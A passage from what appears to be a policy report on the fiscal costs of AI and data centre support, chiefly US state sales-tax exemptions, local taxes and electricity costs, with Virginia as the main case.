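Some of the evidence that countries depend on foreign AI is solid. *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, reports that five cloud companies hold more than 80% of the world's AI computing capacity. It argues that the recurring cost of using foreign models leaves countries with less money to develop their own skills. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* expects rivalry between governments, including American controls on chip exports, to affect whether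 and how developing countries can get AI. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 showed how quickly access can disappear.

A public data centre would not necessarily end the dependence, because the government that built it would usually still rely on American chips, as Britain does, even if it shared the purchase with neighbouring countries. For a heavily indebted country, a small team that can adapt open models and run them on rented machines is probably better value than a large data centre.

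The case for funding language data is the more convincing part of the reply. *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reports that the lack of African languages in large language models has become a major concern for the continent's policymakers. A farmer cannot adopt an advice service that doesn't work in her language, so Grigorian's own policy depends on somebody collecting the data. Foreign companies may not collect it for languages whose speakers have little to spend, so public money would pay for work that might not otherwise be done. The data is also fairly cheap. India's plan reserves 2% of its budget for datasets, or about ₹200 crore ($24 million).

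Adopting AI also requires spending on things such as reliable electricity and internet connections. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* acknowledges that many governments cannot raise this money quickly, and recommends that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund make AI infrastructure a core part of what they finance. But if this financing came as loans, it would add to the debt that worries Grigorian.

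### Costs outside the AI budget

Governments often measure the cost of AI policy badly because much of their support involves no upfront payment. The World Bank warns that generous incentives for data centres, such as discounted electricity or a tax holiday until 2047, can leave the public with much of the risk while companies keep much of the return. Countries that compete for the same investors may also undercut one another until they all give away more than they intended.

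Electricity can be the largest of these costs. If Humain reaches 3 gigawatts and runs at 80% of capacity, it will use about 21 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Each one-cent discount per kilowatt-hour would then save the company about $210 million a year. A state utility offering this discount would have to charge other customers more, invest less or ask the government for money. Saudi power stations also burn some oil that Aramco could export, so part of the cost would appear only as lower export income.

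A government can also give up money by selling land for less than it is worth. If it sells a $50 million site to a data centre company for $5 million, the budget records the $5 million of income but not the $45 million the public has given up. The loss cannot be worked out from the sale price alone, because a stretch of desert with no other buyer may be worth almost nothing, while a plot beside a substation near Mumbai could have held a factory or housing.

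A state loan guarantee costs the government nothing when it is signed. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi Arabia's data centres and cloud services will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if companies build around half of what they have announced. If the state guaranteed all that debt and lenders charged two percentage points less, the borrowers would save $640 million a year. That saving roughly measures the guarantee's value to them, which taxpayers provide by taking on the risk of default. Lenders may charge less even without a written guarantee, because they expect the state to rescue a company that its fund controls.

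Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund could also hide a subsidy. Amin says it will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. If Humain pays $100 million for shares worth $80 million to win such a customer, the extra $20 million is a subsidy for computing, but the accounts will record it as an investment and perhaps, years later, as a loss.

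Governments can record some of these costs in the budget when they commit to them. The United States has done this for federal loan guarantees since the early 1990s by recording the loss it expects over the life of each loan. A ministry using this method would have to request money before guaranteeing a data centre's debt, but the method would still not capture a discount on electricity from a state utility.

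## Tax exemptions for data centres in American states

American states support data centres mainly by not taxing their equipment. Most states charge a sales tax. At a rate of 6%, a company that buys $1 billion of servers would owe $60 million without an exemption. The exemption takes no money out of the treasury, so its cost is known only if officials estimate what companies would have paid.

### A cost that grows with every chip

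Northern Virginia has the largest data centre market in the world, and the state has given large sites a tax exemption since 2010. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's programme evaluator, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), sets out the terms. An operator normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. The operator and its tenants can then buy servers, network equipment, cooling systems and generators tax-free.

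Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data centre in a Virginia county with a 6% sales tax. It spends about $700 million of that on exempt equipment, close to the average share that operators in the state reported for fiscal 2025. The exemption saves the company $42 million when the data centre opens. Operators replace most of their equipment about every five years, and the exemption also covers the replacements. If each new set costs the same, the state and its local governments forgo $126 million over the original purchase and two replacements. If each set costs 50% more than the last, they forgo about $200 million.

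A tax exemption covers each new purchase without another vote, whereas a grant programme ends unless legislators fund it in each budget. Virginia's exemption runs until 2035 and has no ceiling, because companies decide how much to buy. India could halve its AI mission's budget from one year to the next, but Virginia would have to change the law to do the same to its exemption.

### Losses far above the forecasts

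When Virginia renewed the exemption in 2016, it was forecast to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group that criticises the tax break. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the cost at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. The institute calls the latest figure 900 times the original estimate, but it is about 34 times the $56.6 million forecast.

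Texas's early forecasts were further off. Official analyses in 2013 and 2015 predicted "no significant fiscal impact" from its exemption, according to *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026). The Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026) give an early cost estimate of $14.6 million for the 2014–15 two-year budget and a projection of $3.3 billion for 2028–29. In July 2026 the state's chief revenue estimator told the committee that even this projection was out of date, because Texas had since approved many more data centres (Red River Radio, 2026).

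| State | Period | Revenue forgone | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion | State, regional and local sales tax |
| Texas | 2025 | Over $1 billion | State sales tax |
| Indiana | Since 2019 | At least $825 million | State revenue |
| Washington | 2023–26 | $42.4 million | Three urban counties |

The Texas figure comes from KTRK's *Texas gave data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026). The Indiana figure comes from a state-commissioned study described in Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026). The Washington figure comes from the *2026 tax preference review* by the state's legislative auditors, Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas (2026).

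Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and tends to oppose them, has made the widest count of these exemptions. According to Ashley, a blogger who writes about Virginia, the group found that 32 states exempt data centre equipment, 20 of them disclose the cost, and ten of those lose more than $100 million a year. States that have calculated a return lose between 52 and 70 cents of each dollar. There is no reliable national total because the other 12 states don't disclose the cost. Hardy of the news service Stateline writes that Good Jobs First wants every state to report its losses in full, including the effect on local revenue.

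States also check only some of what companies promise in return for exemptions. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Texas had audited 20 of its 138 qualified data centres by July 2026 and found six in breach. At least four of the six had not created the required jobs.

### What Virginia's evaluators found

JLARC hires economists at the University of Virginia to evaluate the state's business incentives (JLARC, *Economic Development Incentives 2025*, 2025). For data centres, the economists start with the tax savings that operators report, which state officials do not verify. They estimate how much of the investment the exemption attracted, then use an economic model to work out the resulting jobs, income and state tax revenue.

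JLARC's staff presented their latest results in November 2026. Companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, and the business that the exemption attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents per dollar saved (Potomac Local News, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*, 2026). The average saving is far below the $1.94 billion for fiscal 2025 because it includes earlier years, when savings were smaller, and probably leaves out local and regional tax. Each $1 million of savings generated 29 jobs (Scott, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*, 2026).

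In 2024, JLARC had estimated the return at 48 cents and the jobs at 84. The most likely reason for the fall is that chips now account for a larger share of spending. Most of the economic benefit comes from construction, when as many as 1,500 people may work on a building that later employs about 50. More expensive chips raise the cost of the exemption without adding construction jobs. Better records may also have contributed, because Virginia began requiring every participating company to report its savings only in 2022.

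Defenders of the exemption point out that other incentives do worse. A columnist at Cardinal News (2026) noted that each dollar of data centre exemptions produced $6.10 of labour income, while no other Virginia incentive produced more than $2.10. In the 2024 comparison, data centres also returned slightly more state revenue per dollar than the average Virginia incentive, which returned 41 cents. But labour income counts an electrician's whole wage as a gain, even if that electrician would otherwise have been wiring a hospital. Because builders are scarce, the true benefit is smaller than $6.10 per dollar.

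### Would the companies have come anyway?

Virginia lost sales tax only on investment that would have come without the exemption. A company that would otherwise have built in Ohio would have paid Virginia no sales tax, so the state gave up nothing by exempting it. A return of 22 cents on the dollar therefore does not mean that Virginia lost the other 78.

In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90% of the exempt investment would not have happened in Virginia without the tax break. If that share still holds, the state could have collected about $81 million of the $811.5 million a year in forgone tax without the exemption, and it gained $179.4 million from the companies the exemption attracted. The exemption would therefore leave the treasury almost $100 million a year better off, before the cost of any extra public services. But this result depends heavily on the 90% estimate, because the state loses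 money if more than about a fifth of the investment would have come anyway.

JLARC acknowledges that nobody can measure this share precisely. Its strongest evidence is that California and northern New Jersey, which have no exemption, have small data centre markets for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. But electricity and land are also expensive there, which could explain much of the pattern. Company representatives told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, but they had an interest in keeping it.

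The share of investment that would not happen without the exemption is probably lower for replacement servers than for new buildings. An operator with a working hall, a grid connection and customers nearby is unlikely to abandon them to avoid a 6% tax on its next set of chips. The Department of Taxation's analysis assumes the opposite and counts existing jobs as saved, on the grounds that a centre might close without new equipment.

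Washington's exemption for urban counties appears to have attracted very little. The auditors found that its users saved $42.4 million and reported adding 53 permanent jobs, or about $800,000 per job. The exemption produced no new data centres, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). Results from urban sites near Seattle may not apply to rural Virginia, but they show that an exemption can have almost no effect.

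Even if the 90% figure is right for Virginia, it can't be right for the country, because much of the investment that Virginia attracts would otherwise have gone to another state. Most of those states offer the same exemption. Each state may be acting sensibly given what its neighbours do, but together they forgo billions in tax revenue on data centres that companies would have built somewhere in the United States anyway.

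The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that sales tax exemptions for data centres are not subsidies. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, says that states almost always exempt business equipment, and that they are right to do so. A sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, and taxing a company's machines as well means taxing part of the final price twice. That principle is sound, but a general rule would cover every business that buys a server, while Virginia's exemption covers only companies that sign an agreement with the state and make a large investment. The Commonwealth Institute reports that five companies received 82% of the benefit.

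### Schools and local taxes

The industry's main reply is that JLARC's 22 cents leaves out local taxes. Virginia's counties tax buildings and computer equipment every year, and the sales-tax exemption does not affect those taxes. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County, west of Washington, D.C., expects $1.3 billion from data centres this year. Mecklenburg County has used such revenue to build schools, while Loudoun and Prince William have cut their property tax rates.

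With local taxes included, estimated revenue exceeds the value of the exemptions. Virginia's Department of Taxation estimates that investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will generate $1.7 billion in state tax and $3.6 billion in local tax over five-year periods, against exemptions worth $3.2 billion, or $1.70 in tax per dollar exempted. In a single boom year, the exemptions can appear to cost much more than property taxes bring in, as opponents say they do, because a company gets its whole saving when it buys the servers while the county collects its tax over several years. On the department's figures, Virginia and its counties together at least break even if no more than about a quarter of the investment would have come without the exemptions.

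The gains and losses fall on different people, though. The state bears almost three quarters of the exemption's cost, but local governments receive about two thirds of the revenue. Unless the state adjusts its grants, pupils in counties without data centres get nothing from Loudoun County's tax base, and their schools may receive less state money.

Counties also undercut one another. On $150 million of computer equipment, a Virginia county could collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years, depending on its tax rate and how quickly it writes down the equipment's value. The waived sales tax on the same equipment would be $9 million at 6%. The equipment tax alone would cover that amount in the highest-tax county, but less than a twentieth of it in the lowest-tax county.

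A more favourable evaluation by University of Georgia researchers found a net gain to the state's economy despite the lost tax, with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operating jobs in 2025, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. At four new sites near Atlanta, servers and electrical equipment added an average of $1.8 billion to the value of each property. An economic gain is easier to achieve than a gain in public revenue, which funds schools.

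### Tax breaks against delay

Companies' finances offer another way to judge whether the exemptions affect where they build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, models a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, the centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. Theeport then changes one condition at a time.

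| Change | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, mostly passed on to buyers | 172 |

Losing typical state incentives costs a data centre's owner about 3.4% of the centre's value, roughly as much as a six-month delay. A state that could connect the site to power six months sooner could therefore drop its tax break and still be about as attractive to the owner.

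Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a large technology company pays for the site from its own profits and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The company rents each chip out for $10 an hour at first, keeps 70% of the capacity in use and replaces the chips every four years. Rental prices fall as the chips age, and later generations of chips bring in similar profits. The researchers discount future income at 6% a year after inflation and add a resale value at the end of twelve years. They average two cases, one in which the company waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs the site on gas turbines until the connection is ready.

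Several of these assumptions favour speed. At $10 an hour, a full site earns nearly $200 million a month, so each month of delay is expensive. If a glut pushed rents down, a delay would cost less and electricity prices would matter more. The model also counts cash flows by whole years, which distorts comparisons of short delays, so the $15 million difference between a six-month delay and losing the incentives means little.

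The result does not refute JLARC's 90% figure, because the model compares countries and values incentives without estimating how often they change a company's choice. Two neighbouring states with equally fast grids may differ in little except tax, and $338 million could then decide which one a company chooses. The same sum probably would not decide between a state that can supply power next year and one that needs three years. The exemptions are therefore likely to move data centres between similar states more than they increase the number built.

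Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public funds on tax cuts or cheap energy for such a lucrative industry. They would keep existing tax breaks only where these get companies to meet a public goal. They would rather shorten the queues for permits and grid connections, and offer the fastest treatment to companies that use clean power or pay for grid upgrades. By the same reasoning, the slow start of the EU's gigafactories may cost investors more than public money can make up for. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that faster approvals and connections carry risks, because a hurried review can miss environmental damage and a rushed connection can strain old equipment.

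### Who pays for the grid

Data centres can also cost households money through their electricity bills. JLARC commissioned a study of Virginia's rates and found that data centres currently pay the full cost of serving them. But it expects their growth to raise the monthly bill of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, by $14 to $37 by 2040, after inflation.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A utility sells 100 units of power and spends $100 million a year on plants and lines. Households use half the power and pay $50 million. Data centres then double the demand, and the new plants and lines cost twice as much per unit as the old ones, or $200 million a year. The utility must now recover $300 million from 200 units, so the price per unit rises by half. Households pay $75 million for the same power as before, even though the data centres pay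 the same price per unit as everyone else.

JLARC also identified the risk that a utility will build for data centres that never open or soon close, leaving its remaining customers to pay for the unused capacity.

So far, data centres explain only part of the rise in American electricity bills. The National Taxpayers Union cites an April 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that fuel costs were the largest cause of higher retail prices between 2024 and 2025. In the region served by PJM, the grid operator that covers Virginia and much of the Midwest, average wholesale costs rose by 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. If utilities passed on the full increase, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $9 more each month. These averages do not separate the effect of data centres from that of fuel or old power stations, so they cannot show how much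 data centres added to bills.

Some states are moving more of the cost to data centres. JLARC had suggested a separate customer class for them, and in November 2025 Virginia's utility regulator approved one for Dominion's largest users, starting in 2027. These customers will pay for most of the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it. With an 85% minimum, for example, a company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85, which leaves much less for households to cover.

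In June 2026, Virginia's legislature passed the first American tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). Such a tax raises revenue for the state, but it lowers household bills only if legislators spend the money on reducing them or if data centres use less power. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that Texas Governor Greg Abbott plans to ask the legislature to change how the state divides infrastructure costs.

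### Repeals and limits

Virginia's electricity tax was a compromise after the state Senate tried to repeal the exemption. The governor, Abigail Spanberger, and the House of Delegates opposed repeal on the grounds that it would amount to breaking a contract, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The dispute lasted so long that the legislature ended its regular session without a budget. The exemption survived because repeal needed the approval of both chambers.

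Washington State made a narrower cut with a law signed in April 2026, which ended the exemption for replacement servers at existing data centres from July, according to Uptime Institute (2026), a data centre research firm. These purchases are the least likely to depend on a tax break, so the state should gain revenue without losing many new sites. In December, after the audit of the urban exemption, lawmakers and the governor were moving to end that exemption as well.

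Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium on exemptions. Harpel (2026), a consultant on business incentives, also lists Arizona and Illinois among the states with a suspension or moratorium, and Pennsylvania and Utah among those adding conditions. North Carolina is considering phasing out or revising its exemption. Minnesota ended its exemption for data centres' electricity in 2025 but extended the one for equipment. In Texas, the chair of the Senate finance committee has called the cost "unsustainable", and Warner and Thornton expect the 2027 legislature to consider cutting the exemption even for existing projects. Including existing projects would raise the most revenue at first, since those buildings can't move, but companies might then demand better terms before trusting the state again.
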